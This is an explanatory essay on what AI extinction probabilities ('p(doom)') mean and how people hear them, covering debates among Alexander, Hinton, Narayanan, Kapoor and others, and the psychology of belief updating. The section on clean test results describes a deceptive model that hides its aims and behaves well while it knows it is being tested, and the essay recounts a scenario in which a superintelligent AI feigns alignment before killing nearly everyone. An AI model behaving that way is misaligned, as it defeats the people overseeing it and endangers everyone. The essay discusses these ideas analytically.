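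Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders agreed with him and promised a bill to pause AI development. Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the UN, was shocked, and thought some of it could be marketing, since both companies were preparing to list on the stock market. Coxon denied that his warning was a marketing stunt.

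The number was not new. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) lists similar ones, including an estimate of 10% to 20% from Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks. Axios describes AI researchers as speaking "a probabilistic dialect". Inside a lab, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. People outside labs compare it with the risks they accept from a plane or a drug, and almost nobody would board a plane with a one-in-ten chance of crashing.

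The researcher's brother was relieved to hear 10%, while many of these readers were horrified. Both reactions are understandable, because a listener given only the number has to choose what to compare it with. Ten percent is low compared with the 50% chance at which people begin to expect something, and very high compared with the chance of killing everyone that they assumed a company would tolerate.

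### Degrees of belief about a single event

Scott Alexander had already defended such numbers in his Astral Codex Ten post *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*. His case depends on three premises. The first is that people hold beliefs about one-off events with different degrees of confidence, even though these events have no record of repeated cases from which to count a frequency. The second is that numbers express those degrees more clearly than words. The third is that once people state their beliefs clearly, others can compare and score them.

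To show that people already hold degrees of belief about events that have never happened, Alexander imagines experts hired by space agencies to find out whether people can land on Mars by 2050. The experts discover that every planned rocket has a fatal flaw and that better ones would take decades. They have no mathematical model, but nobody would object if their leader reported that a landing by 2050 was very unlikely. A trip to Pluto by then is also very unlikely, and a trip to the Andromeda galaxy is far less likely.

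Critics of p(doom) can accept all this and still doubt that anyone knows enough about AI for a particular degree of belief to mean much. Hinton has the same doubt about his own estimate. In a 2025 interview, quoted in Fortune's *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub*, he said the chance that AI takes control was "very likely more than 1% and very likely less than 99%", and called his 10% to 20% a "wild guess". *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) quotes him telling CNN in August 2026 that people who offer such probabilities are "just giving you their gut feeling". Hinton can consistently have a credence and think it is based on very little. A set of credences might describe his opinion better than a single one.

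Alexander replies that a probability isn't supposed to show how much someone knows. The chance of heads is 50% both for a coin known to be fair and for one that is probably biased in an unknown direction. He is right about the next toss. But suppose each coin lands heads eight times in ten tosses. The fair coin still has a 50% chance of heads, while someone who initially thought every degree of bias equally likely should now say 75% for the other coin. Someone who has to bet immediately needs only the original 50%, but someone who could pay to see ten more tosses first would want to know which coin it was. A government deciding whether to act now or fund more research is in a similar position, so it needs to know both an expert's credence and how firmly the expert holds it.

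Alexander answers that anyone who wants to know this can ask. That works in conversation, but not for millions of people reading a post.

He also argues that someone with no knowledge at all about whether AI could destroy the world should say 50%. But the answer depends on how we divide up the possibilities. If there are two (AI destroys the world, or it doesn't), each gets a half. If there are three (AI destroys it, something else does, or it survives), each gets a third. The rest of his argument doesn't need this claim, because he argues that nobody is that ignorant. Past technologies have not destroyed the world, which is a reason for a low prior. But AI is more likely to do so than a new nutcracker, which is a reason not to treat it as a typical technology.

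### Whether numbers are clearer than words

Whole percentages give a speaker about a hundred options instead of the two that "likely" and "unlikely" provide. A space agency might plan differently for a 5% chance of reaching Mars than for a 25% chance, but "unlikely" covers both. Alexander adds that good forecasters use the extra precision. When superforecasters say 23%, the event happens closer to 23% of the time than to 20%.

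This clarity is lost if people don't agree on what the number refers to. Hubinger gave a deadline and a specific outcome, the death of all humans. Others are vaguer. Scribner points out that some people use "doom" only for extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or the loss of human control over society. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that 272 experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years. But in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert surveyed in May and June 2026 saw a 1% chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of the world's people by 2030, even if AI advanced rapidly. Much of that gap probably comes from what each group counted as a catastrophe.

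Deadlines also change as people repeat a number. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) gave Hubinger's deadline as 2030. If the yearly risk is constant, a 10% risk over a decade is about 1% a year, but the same risk by the end of 2030 is about 2.4% a year.

Even when people agree on the event, they can disagree about whether its probability is high. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, once described herself as a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor tell this story in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They would call someone a techno-optimist only if the figure were about a thousand times lower. They would prefer to "cut the charade of quantification", because they think experts turn vague fears into precise-looking numbers and policymakers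 then turn the numbers back into vague fears.

However, the story also supports Alexander. If Khan had said only that she was optimistic about AI, nobody would have learned that she put the chance of catastrophe at one in seven. Her number left her attitude unclear, but it exposed a disagreement that the word "optimist" would have hidden.

### Whether anyone can score the numbers

Alexander's best example of useful one-off probabilities comes from Samotsvety, a forecasting team that businesses hire. Suppose Samotsvety gives a 17% chance that a president will be impeached. Nobody can run that presidency a hundred times, but the team is well calibrated, and an oil trader who relied on its numbers would make better decisions than one who picked numbers at random. Alexander sees no good reason to deny that 17% is the chance of impeachment. If someone objects to the word "probability", he offers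 to call it "shmrobability" and use it in the same way.

Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree with him that one-off events can have probabilities. They object that nobody has a good way of estimating or testing this particular probability, and they consider three possible sources of support for an estimate.

One way to estimate a probability is from a record of similar cases, or reference class. An insurer estimates a driver's risk from accidents among similar drivers, and the answer might vary by 20% depending on which drivers it counts. For AI there are only remote comparisons, such as animal extinctions and the industrial revolution. In *AI Reference Classes*, Freitas Groff (2023) used such comparisons to estimate a prior for human extinction from advanced AI by 2070. His estimates ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how he chose and combined the classes. He concluded that concern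 about AI does not rest only on speculation, and that most of the classes did not support odds of doom above 50%. These conclusions are useful, but his highest estimate is still more than 1,600 times his lowest.

A tested theory can also provide a probability for an event that has never happened. Nobody has recorded an asteroid strike large enough to end civilization, but scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and know how frequency falls as size increases, so they can extrapolate to large ones. No comparable theory links the abilities of an AI system to the chance that people will lose control of it.

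The last is a forecaster's track record. Samotsvety's success with politics is a reason to trust its forecast of the next impeachment, but Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that such skill carries over to an event so unlike anything the team has forecast before. In the 2022 tournament that compared superforecasters with AI experts, the middle half of the experts' estimates of extinction from AI by 2100 ran from 0.25% to 12%, while three quarters of the superforecasters gave 1% or less. The Forecasting Research Institute reports in *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* that people who gave higher estimates for AI also tended to give higher ones for biological and nuclear risks. They may have thought AI would make the other dangers worse, but we would expect the same pattern if the estimates mostly reflected how pessimistic each person was in general.

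Alexander concedes that people should hold probabilities about AI more lightly than those about Mars or impeachment, but he still thinks a probability is the best way to express a lightly held opinion. He seems right about that, and Narayanan and Kapoor seem right that such an opinion is weak evidence. Hubinger's figure expresses his own opinion, but how much it should change anyone else's credence depends on how he arrived at it.

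In *The problem with P(doom)*, the economist and journalist Tim Harford (2026) doubts that a better number would help much. He observes that people make forecasts to start a conversation, attract attention or build a reputation, as well as to make decisions. Even an accurate forecast can fail to help with a decision. Harford describes a maker of mainframe computers whose planners carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power, perhaps correctly, but didn't consider whether people would want that power in mainframes or in laptops and game consoles.

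A p(doom) of 10% has the same weakness, because a regulator can't tell from it whether to guard against engineered viruses or against software that resists being switched off. Benthall (2026) adds in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)* that the evidence on many of these dangers lies outside AI research. An expert on aligning AI has no special knowledge of whether anyone could make a virus that killed everybody, which is a question for biologists.

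Still, someone has to decide how much attention AI should get, and that depends partly on the overall risk. Harford himself complains that talk of AI doom distracts people from nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. To show that this distraction is a mistake, he would have to compare how likely and how bad each risk is, including AI doom, which would require at least a rough p(doom).

### What listeners infer from an expert's number

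Shendruk calls p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign". The complaint is that listeners unfamiliar with Bayesian thinking take the number for something more. Someone who has spent years among Bayesians might agree that it is a hunch but see no problem, since a credence is supposed to be a person's own opinion.

The software engineer Jake Gold made this argument in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* (2026), six days after Coxon resigned. He says that most non-technical people who hear "10%" from the head of alignment science at Anthropic assume it is an expert estimate based on evidence. During the COVID pandemic, epidemiologists could draw on earlier outbreaks and well-tested biology, but nobody has comparable evidence for extinction caused by AI. Gold also points out that Hubinger graduated only in 2019, but this matters less, because another thirty years of work would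 not have given him data on such extinctions.

The same objection appeared on LessWrong, where readers are used to personal probabilities, in Valentine's post *Probability, in public communication, is not just "a report of subjective uncertainty"* (20 November 2026). Valentine explains that among such readers "a 20% chance that AI kills everyone" means roughly that it is unlikely but far from impossible. Most of the probabilities that other people meet come from rain forecasts, surgeons and opinion polls, which rely on well-understood procedures. So when an expert gives a number about her own subject, these people infer that she followed such a procedure too. Valentine compares her to a financial adviser who says a portfolio has a 0.05% chance of going bust and later admits that this was a guess. The client would be angry even if the adviser had reported her credence honestly.

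Someone who makes this inference may be updating correctly from a false premise. Suppose, with made-up figures, that a listener starts with a 1% credence that AI is extremely dangerous. If she thinks Hubinger used a tested method, she might judge his warning 20 times as likely if the danger is real as if it isn't. Her odds would then go from 1:99 to 20:99, or about 17%. If she knew he was guessing, she might use a likelihood ratio of 2 instead and end up at about 2%. She follows Bayes' theorem in both cases, and the results differ only because of what she believes about the source of the number, so she has good reason to feel misled when she finds out that he was guessing.

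Valentine offers four other ways for an expert to speak, none of which he thinks solves the problem.

| What the expert could do | Cost |
|---|---|
| Say that there are no good models and that researchers disagree on basic assumptions, then give the number she would choose if forced to | People who quote her usually drop the explanation |
| Say that there is "a small but serious chance" | Listeners never learn her estimate |
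| Quote the median from a survey of researchers, with its margin of error | The number is not her own opinion |
| Decline to give a number, but say that the risk is far too high and should be the most important policy priority | Listeners learn very little |

Hinton's remarks illustrate the first drawback. In September 2026 he told the BBC that 10% was "not unreasonable" and, as Harford reports, added that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate". Semafor's headline, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026), reflects only the first remark, which supports the warning.

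Besides the problem Valentine mentions, a survey median can mislead because it sounds even more like the result of a procedure. The procedure is real, but it measures researchers' opinions rather than the danger. Shendruk compares taking the median to turning "a bunch of baseless numbers into a single baseless number".

Gold would have experts explain how things could go wrong and leave out the number. This avoids a false impression of evidence, but it also makes it harder to hold experts to their warnings. Harford recalls that the psychologist Philip Tetlock began testing experts' forecasts because so many were too vague to be judged wrong afterwards. It seems better to give the number and say openly that it is a guess, because listeners then learn both the expert's credence and how little supports it. However, people may quote the number without the admission, or overlook the admission.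 Hubinger wrote "I personally think", and many people still took the estimate for a finding. "My guess is" might work better, because it is harder to separate from the number.

### How people hear the chance of a single event

Even rain forecasts, which do come from a procedure, confuse people. In a study published in 2005, Gerd Gigerenzer and colleagues asked pedestrians in five cities what "a 30% chance of rain tomorrow" means. Meteorologists mean that it rains on about three in ten days like tomorrow. Most people in New York chose this answer, but people in Amsterdam, Athens, Berlin and Milan rated it the least appropriate answer and preferred "it will rain tomorrow for 30% of the time". A meteorologist can clear up the confusion by explaining which days the percentage refers to, but Hubinger can't do the same because he has no class of similar decades to refer to.

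The psychologists Craig Fox and Gülden Ülkümen argued in 2011 that people distinguish two kinds of uncertainty, chance in the world (as with the next roll of a die) and doubt in the mind (as when someone can't remember which of two cities is larger). English speakers tend to say "there is a 90% chance" when they mean chance and "I am 90% sure" when they mean doubt. Ülkümen, Fox and Bertram Malle reported evidence for this in 2016, from ordinary usage and experiments.

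For a Bayesian, "there is a 10% chance that AI kills everyone" and "I'm 90% sure that AI won't kill everyone" express the same credence. But a listener who follows the usual convention will take the first as a claim about how the world works, as if history were a wheel with one deadly slot in ten. She can then reasonably ask how anyone could know how many slots are deadly. The second phrasing avoids that question but sounds much more comforting.

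The probabilities people give also depend on the kind of uncertainty they have in mind. David Tannenbaum, Fox and Ülkümen asked basketball fans how likely each team was to win various games in a tournament. Fans who thought of results as knowable in advance gave more extreme probabilities, closer to 0 or 1, than those who thought of them as random, even though they all broadly agreed about which teams were stronger. The same may happen with AI, although the study did not cover forecasts of extinction. Someone who thinks that alignment either can or can't be solved in time, and that we just don't know which, may give a more extreme probability than someone who thinks the outcome depends on thousands of accidents, even if both have read the same arguments.

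People also use some numbers as figures of speech. In *Fifty–Fifty = 50%?* (1999), Baruch Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin argued that many people who answer "50" in surveys mean "fifty-fifty", as in "I have no idea". Such answers were more common when people had to produce a number themselves than when they marked a scale showing all the numbers from 0 to 100. In a later study with Susan Millstein and Bonnie Halpern-Felsher, they found fewer answers of 50 when a question asked what percentage of a population would suffer some harm than when it asked about one person's risk. Bruine de Bruin and Katherine Carman then asked 1,020 people for their chances of living or dying in the next ten years, and whether each answer was a good estimate or meant they didn't know. People who answered 50% were more likely than others to say they didn't know.

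People who say "fifty-fifty" to mean "I don't know" could badly distort an average p(doom). If nine people say 2% and a tenth says "fifty-fifty" because she has never thought about it, the mean is 6.8%, more than three times the estimate of everyone with an opinion. The median is still 2%. Alexander claims that a person with no knowledge should say 50%, but he would treat that number as a credence, and so as a reason to be terrified of AI. Someone who says "fifty-fifty" because she doesn't know has not told us that she would bet on extinction at even odds.

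Gideon Keren and Karl Halvor Teigen argued in 2001 that non-specialists want a forecast to tell them what will happen, so they tend to hear a probability well above 50% as "yes" and one well below it as "no". Suppose one forecaster gives a 90% chance of rain on each of four days, another gives 75%, and it rains on three of the four. The forecaster who said 75% was perfectly calibrated, but people tend to prefer the one who said 90%, because she came closer to a definite prediction and was usually right.

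In another paper that year, Keren and Teigen proposed that people take a probability as a measure of how strongly things are tending towards an outcome. People would therefore expect a more probable outcome to come sooner, more often and with more force. This is a fair rule of thumb for rain, since a high chance of rain often goes with heavier rain. But it works badly for extinction, which is equally severe whether its probability is 10% or 90%. A listener who relies on the rule will take a 10% chance of catastrophe to mean the chance of a small or distant catastrophe, and will then multiply the 10% by too small a harm.

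These experiments involved rain and other familiar outcomes, so they can't explain why so many readers were alarmed in September. Hubinger's post differed in at least two ways. The outcome was one that people would normally rate at almost zero, and Hubinger's employer was building the technology. Both differences encourage the comparison with a plane, where a 10% risk is plainly far too high.

### What would make the numbers checkable

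Even if Hubinger is right that the risk of extinction is above 10%, people will most likely still be alive in 2036. Their survival would be only weak evidence about who was right, and if everyone dies, nobody will be left to score the forecast. Suppose he puts the chance of extinction at exactly 10% and a sceptic puts it at 0.1%. Survival has a probability of 90% on his view and 99.9% on hers, so the likelihood ratio is only 1.11 in her favour. Someone who had thought the two views equally likely would move from 50% to about 53% in favour of the sceptic.

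Scoring forecasters on other rare events is difficult too. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability, but one of them never reports less than 1%. If the two forecast different sets of events, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1, they would need about a trillion forecasts before we could be 95% sure that the one who reports true probabilities would have the better Brier score. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that nobody could detect a habit of exaggerating rare risks.

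That conclusion is too strong. The trillion comes from mixing the rare events with a hundred times as many ordinary ones, and from giving the two forecasters different events, so that luck outweighs the difference between them. We could instead look only at the rare events. If a forecaster gives 1% to each of 500 unrelated events and none of them happens, she has probably been exaggerating, since well-calibrated forecasts would produce that result less than 1% of the time (0.99^500 is about 0.007). This test would require a great many rare events, and doing well on it would not prove that someone was good at forecasting extinction, but it could show that she didn't generally exaggerate small risks.

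Forecasts of smaller AI disasters are closer to the subject. Harford describes the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project involving Tetlock in which AI forecasters estimate the chance of harms ranging from the loss of a billion pounds or a thousand lives to the death of a tenth of the world's population. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, such forecasters are usually leading models, such as ChatGPT or Claude, adapted for the task, and some have been beating prediction markets. The forecasters put the chance that AI kills around a billion people at less than 0.5% by 2030 and less than 5% by 2050. No one can check those figures soon, but the estimates for smaller losses will be settled often enough to score.

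The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel whether AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median expert said 62%, the median superforecaster 70%, and members of the public only 35%. In 2022 the superforecasters' estimates of extinction had been much lower than the experts', but they thought this smaller harm slightly more likely than the experts did, so evidently someone can think extinction is very unlikely without thinking AI is safe.

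The exact threshold also matters a great deal. Metaculus' *Before 2032, will we see an event precipitated by AI malfunction* sets a threshold of at least 100 deaths or $1 billion of damage, and in January 2025 its forecasters put the chance at 80%. The Institute's experts and superforecasters gave their event no more than a one-in-four chance of happening by 2031, perhaps partly because their financial threshold was a hundred times higher.

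A smaller disaster could raise one person's p(doom) and lower another's. It would be evidence that AI systems can escape control or that people misuse them, but it might also frighten governments into acting. Some of the Institute's forecasters expected this reaction, and thought that protective rules would follow before any disaster could kill a tenth of the world's population. Forecasters would therefore need to say in advance which way a smaller disaster would move their estimates, and why.

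The risk also depends on how people respond to it, which makes it harder to estimate. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that astronomers can calculate the chance of an asteroid strike by assuming that nobody tries to deflect the asteroid. AI risk has no such baseline, because companies are already trying to make their systems do what users want. Hubinger's 10% presumably includes some guess about how hard people will try to prevent a catastrophe. If his warning persuades them to try harder, the risk may fall without his estimate having been wrong.

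Forecasters can address part of this by giving a separate estimate for each condition. The Institute's experts put the chance that AI kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2050 at 1% if AI progresses slowly up to 2030 and 5% if it progresses rapidly. By 2030 it should be fairly clear how fast AI has progressed. People whose overall estimates differ only because they expect different speeds should then agree more closely, while people who disagree about how dangerous rapid progress would be will discover that disagreement.

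Researchers have also looked for early events that ought to change people's minds about the larger risk. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 AI experts and 3 superforecasters, and drew 75 forecasting questions from the interviews. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes an attempt to settle the disagreement directly, with 22 participants. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. Together they searched for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would bring their estimates closer. They expected the answer to one of the best questions to narrow the gap of about 20 percentage points by about one point.

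## What counts as evidence, and who must prove what

The 22 people in that collaboration searched hard for a fact that would bring their estimates one percentage point closer together. Many non-specialists would not call such a fact evidence. They see a claim as either proven or something they can set aside until someone proves it. When the researcher admits to her brother that nobody has proven AI could kill everyone, he may feel that she has lost the argument.

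Under conditionalization, a person should raise her credence in a claim after any observation that is more probable if the claim is true than if it is false. She cannot set the claim aside, and small rises can add up. In the medical test with a 1% base rate, a positive result left the patient with odds of illness of only 10 to 99. If a second test, equally accurate and with errors independent of the first, is also positive, the odds rise tenfold again, to 100 to 99, and she is slightly more likely to be ill than healthy. A doctor who ignored each result because it proved nothing would still say 1%. According to Piccione and Rubinstein, in *Failing to correctly aggregate signals*, people generally fail to recognize that two weak signs of a rare event can together be strong evidence for it.

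### How far people move

Psychologists have given people problems with a known answer to measure how much they change their minds. Suppose one bag holds 700 red and 300 blue poker chips, and another holds 300 red and 700 blue. Someone picks a bag by tossing a coin and draws 12 chips, putting each one back before drawing the next. Eight are red and four are blue. How likely is it that this is the mostly red bag? Each red chip multiplies the odds by 7/3 and each blue chip divides them by 7/3, so the four extra red chips bring the odds to about 30 to 1, or 97%. Most people say between 70% and 80%, although a single red chip would justify 70%.

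The psychologist Ward Edwards, who devised this example, called such people conservative. In *Conservatism in human information processing* (1968), he estimated that it takes two to five observations to change people's opinions as much as one observation should. He thought people understood what each chip meant but combined the chips incorrectly. *Conservatism in a simple probability inference task* (Phillips and Edwards, 1966) reports three experiments, which found that people revised their opinions too little whatever the prior was. The shortfall was smaller when people were paid for good answers and when each chip was less informative.

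In the earlier studies that used a single observation of this kind, the chip or card always matched its source at least 60% of the time. Decades later, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2025) tested much weaker evidence in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*. They told 500 people about two decks of several hundred cards or more, one with more spades and the other with more diamonds. A computer picked a deck at random and showed one card from it, and participants gave the probability that it came from each deck. The mix of cards varied between rounds, so that the card should have raised the probability of the likelier deck from 50% to only 50.5% in some rounds and to 95% in others.

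Nearly everyone moved in the right direction, but participants treated the weakest evidence as more than twice as strong as it was, and the strongest as about two thirds as strong. Strength here means the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, which adds up from one observation to the next. On the curve that Augenblick and colleagues fitted to the answers, a card that should have raised a credence to 52.5% raised it to about 54%, and one that should have raised it to 95% raised it to only 88%. Participants went from overreacting to underreacting at cards that justified a credence of 64%, a likelihood ratio of about 1.8.

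Augenblick and colleagues propose that people usually know which way a piece of evidence points but have only a rough idea of how strong it is, so they treat it as moderately strong. If this is right, people with a better idea of its strength should make smaller errors, and they did. The pattern was weaker in later rounds, when people had practised, and among people who did well on a test of cognitive reflection. When the decks were identical, 96% of answers were exactly 50%, so reluctance to leave an estimate unchanged doesn't explain the errors alone.

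A card game resembles a maths exam, so the same researchers also asked 500 basketball fans how far a basket should change a team's chance of winning. Fans overreacted to early baskets, which are weak evidence of who will win, and underreacted to baskets near the end. Prices in betting and financial markets showed the same pattern, so people evidently make this mistake even with a lot of money at stake. For example, the prices of options on the American stock market moved too much in response to news months before the options expired, but not in the last two weeks.

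In these results, people who are given a weak clue and asked what it shows make too much of it, which doesn't fit the view that the public ignores everything short of proof. One alarming story about a chatbot might therefore move readers too far, the opposite of what specialists complain about. However, the participants had to look at the card, whereas a newspaper reader may skip the story. The participants also knew which deck the card favoured. Augenblick and colleagues expect people to move too little when they aren't sure which way the evidence points, and *Biases in Belief Updating Within and Across Domains* (a later model) implies that the pattern can break down when people overlook several features of a problem at once. Evidence about AI is often confusing in this way, particularly when the evidence is that nothing bad has happened.

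### What a clean test shows

Suppose a safety team has a credence of 20% that a new model is deceptive, meaning that it hides aims its developers would not want it to have. The team has a test that flags half of deceptive models and 5% of honest ones. Of 1,000 such models, we would expect 200 to be deceptive. The test would flag 100 of those and 40 of the 800 honest ones. If the test flags the new model, the team's credence should rise to 100/140, or about 71%. If it doesn't, their credence should fall to 100/860, or about 12%.

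So a clean result is fairly good evidence of honesty, because the test would have had a 50% chance of catching a deceptive model. Before running it, the team should expect a 14% chance of a flag and an 86% chance of a clean result. The two posteriors, weighted by these chances, must average to the 20% prior.

A specialist may think the test is much worse than this. A deceptive model that can tell when people are testing it has a reason to behave well until they stop, so perhaps the test would flag only one deceptive model in ten. The table shows how much depends on that figure, with the prior fixed at 20% and the test flagging 5% of honest models in every row.

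| Share of deceptive models flagged | Chance of a flag | Credence after a flag | Credence after a clean result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 14% | 71% | 12% |
| 10% | 6% | 33% | 19% |
| 1% | 4% | 5% | 21% |

With a detection rate of 10%, a clean result lowers the credence only from 20% to 19%. Ten clean results would lower it to about 13% if the tests caught deception independently of each other. But if every model gives the same result on all ten tests, the last nine add nothing. So a long record of good behaviour may not move a specialist, even if her brother finds it very reassuring.

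She can reasonably treat a flag as a serious warning and shrug when the test finds nothing, provided that a flag is unlikely enough. To him, this sounds unfalsifiable, like a conspiracy believer's claim that missing documents only show how well the conspirators covered their tracks. But in the second row of the table, a clean result would lower her credence, though by less than one point. A flag would raise it by 13 points, but she expects a clean result about 16 times as often.

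She would break the norm if both results made her more worried. If she knows her credence will be above 20% whatever the test shows, it should be above 20% now. She can still treat a clean result as a bad sign if she thinks deceptive models are so careful that they pass more often than honest ones, as in the last row of the table. But then she has to accept that a flag would be good news and would lower her credence to 5%. People who find clean results suspicious seldom say that a flag would relieve them.

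A less obvious way to break the norm is to choose the detection rate after seeing the result. Someone who thought beforehand that the test would catch half of deceptive models can't say after a clean result that it would have caught only a tenth, unless she has learned something new about the test. Her brother could ask her for the figure and her reasons in advance. Researchers can also check the figure by training some models to deceive and counting how many the test flags. That isn't conclusive, since models that became deceptive by accident might be harder to catch, but the two of them could then discuss how well the test works and not only her temperament.

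The same reasoning applies to the world as a whole. In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), Steven Pinker approvingly quotes the journalist Gregg Easterbrook: "if a collapse were coming, its signs ought to be somewhere". *A Detailed Critique of One Section of Steven Pinker's Chapter "Existential Threats"* replies that there are such signs, in the climate and in the loss of species. Easterbrook's principle is sound for collapses that build up visibly, but it applies to AI only if an AI catastrophe would give warning.

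Some of the best-known AI risk scenarios would give almost no evidence of danger before the catastrophe. Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, quotes the forecast *AI 2027*, which Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025. In one of its endings, a superintelligent AI waits until people think they have solved alignment. It cures most diseases and ends poverty, and then kills nearly everyone with biological weapons in 2030. Until then, the world looks as it would if the AI were safe, so years of good news would hardly lower anyone's credence in this ending, but couldn't raise it either. Reasons to take the scenario seriously must come from elsewhere, such as experiments in which less capable models are caught deceiving their developers.

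### The record of failed predictions

People have predicted the end of the world many times, and it hasn't happened. The catastrophe predicted in *The Population Bomb* didn't occur, and the Y2K bug didn't bring down civilization at the end of 1999. Citing these failed predictions against a new one is an argument from a base rate, so a Bayesian can't dismiss it as a failure to think in probabilities.

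Laplace had a formula for estimating a probability from such a record. If someone starts with no idea how often predictions of a certain kind come true, and then sees *n* of them fail and none succeed, the chance that the next one comes true is 1/(*n* + 2). After 50 failed warnings about technology and population, that is about 2%. But the result depends on which predictions we count. If we add a thousand failed religious prophecies, the chance falls to about 0.1%. If we count only warnings from the scientists who built the technology in question, there are too few cases for the formula to be much use. Freitas Groff met the same problem with his reference classes for AI.

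The record also cannot include a correct prediction of human extinction, because nobody would be left to count it. Survivors will therefore find that every such prediction failed, however dangerous the past was. This limitation applies only to extinction, since many people would have survived to record the predicted famines or computer network collapses if they had happened. It also takes away a reason to think the risk is low without giving any reason to think it is high.

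Failed predictions can also be evidence about the people who make them. In Aesop's fable, the villagers were right to stop treating the boy's cries as evidence, because he cried wolf whether or not there was one. In Bayesian terms, the likelihood ratio of a cry had fallen to about 1. But the false alarms hadn't made wolves any rarer, and a villager who saw tracks near the sheep should still have worried. If people forecast doom from every new technology, a listener has a good reason to discount the mere fact that someone is forecasting it from AI, but that is no reason to discount the arguments or what she can see AI doing.

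Past statements can be used against either side. Alexander has collected Pinker's own statements about the limits of AI, going back to 2019. In 2022, the two took part in an argument over the psychologist Gary Marcus's observation that the language models of the day failed at simple problems, such as saying how many trophies are on a table after someone puts down two and then adds another. Alexander expected larger models to stop making such mistakes, and Pinker doubted it. In 2023, Pinker noted that models still couldn't work out that a person who was alive in the morning and the evening had been alive in the afternoon, and wrote that he doubted AI would "improve exponentially". Later models solved these problems easily.

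If failed forecasts of doom count against new ones, failed forecasts that AI is about to stall should count against new forecasts of a stall. Alexander accepts that progress will level off eventually, but argues that nobody has a good reason to expect this just below human ability. He seems right, but this doesn't settle the argument about extinction, because Pinker can grant that he underestimated the models and still deny that a more capable model is more likely to kill anyone.

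### Extraordinary claims

The astronomer Carl Sagan popularized the saying that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. Laplace had made the same point with his example of the witness and the white ball. Under the probabilistic norms, the saying is true if an extraordinary claim means one with a very low prior and extraordinary evidence means evidence with a very high likelihood ratio.

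The saying "extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence" is about what it takes to make a claim probable. If someone's prior for an AI catastrophe is 1 in 1,000, the evidence would need a likelihood ratio of 999 to bring her to 50%, 111 to bring her to 10%, and about 10 to bring her to 1%. Probabilistic norms allow a listener to demand extraordinary evidence before he will *believe* in the catastrophe, but not to treat its probability as zero until he gets that evidence.

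The harder dispute is over whether the claim is extraordinary. The LessWrong post *Ordinary claims require ordinary evidence* (2023), by blake8086, argues that it isn't, because it follows from five ordinary premises: AI keeps getting better; greater intelligence always helps; nobody knows how to give an AI human values; resources are finite, so an AI will compete with people for them; and people couldn't stop an AI more intelligent than they are. The user therefore considers it extraordinary to claim that AI will be safe.

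One reader replied that every rational person thinks their conclusions follow naturally from what they know, so by this standard nobody's own claim would ever be extraordinary. This is a good objection, since a claim doesn't become probable just because someone can derive it from premises they find obvious. Another reader agreed with the conclusion but thought several of the premises would seem doubtful or plainly false to most people, who have seen many films in which the heroes stop the machine.

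The second reader called the claim ordinary for a different reason, which is that most people already think AI is dangerous. Many specialists also take the danger seriously. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites a 2024 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues of 1,580 AI researchers who had presented papers at major conferences. More than half of them thought there was at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. But Sagan's saying is about the event, which can be unlike anything that has ever happened even if many people expect it. The survey is better understood as a piece of evidence, whose weight depends on how well AI researchers can judge such things.

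In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Williams (2026) distinguishes the direction of change from its speed and scale. He describes a cluster of views common among people who work on AI safety: within a few years AI will do most of the work of improving AI, this will quickly produce systems far more capable than any human, and those systems will transform the world soon afterwards. Each view makes a claim about direction and a claim about speed and scale. Someone who has watched the past few years of progress needs little more evidence for the direction. The speed will seem extraordinary to anyone who starts from earlier technologies, since electricity and the internet took decades to change how people live, but it may not seem so to anyone who starts from AI's own recent record. Two people could therefore agree on every fact about both records and still have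 different priors.

### Burden of proof as a rule for deciding

When people can't agree on a prior, they often argue about who has the burden of proof. Those who doubt the danger say nobody has shown AI to be dangerous, and those who fear it say nobody has shown it to be safe. Both statements are true, but we can't infer from either how probable a catastrophe is, because a burden of proof is a rule for deciding what to do when the evidence is inconclusive.

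Criminal trials show the difference. A juror who is 80% sure that a man stole a car should vote to acquit him, because conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. She still thinks he is probably guilty, and can sensibly refuse to lend him her own car. The threshold for conviction depends on how bad a wrongful conviction is compared with a wrongful acquittal. The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone held that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If we take that to mean that a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, a jury should convict only when the probability of guilt is above 10/11, or about 91%.

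Laws can also place the burden of proof differently for similar products. In the United States, a company must show that a new drug is safe before selling it, whereas the regulator must show that a dietary supplement is unsafe before taking it off the shelves. If the evidence about a drug and a supplement is equally thin, the drug stays in the laboratory and the supplement goes on sale, even though a careful chemist might have the same credence that each is harmful.

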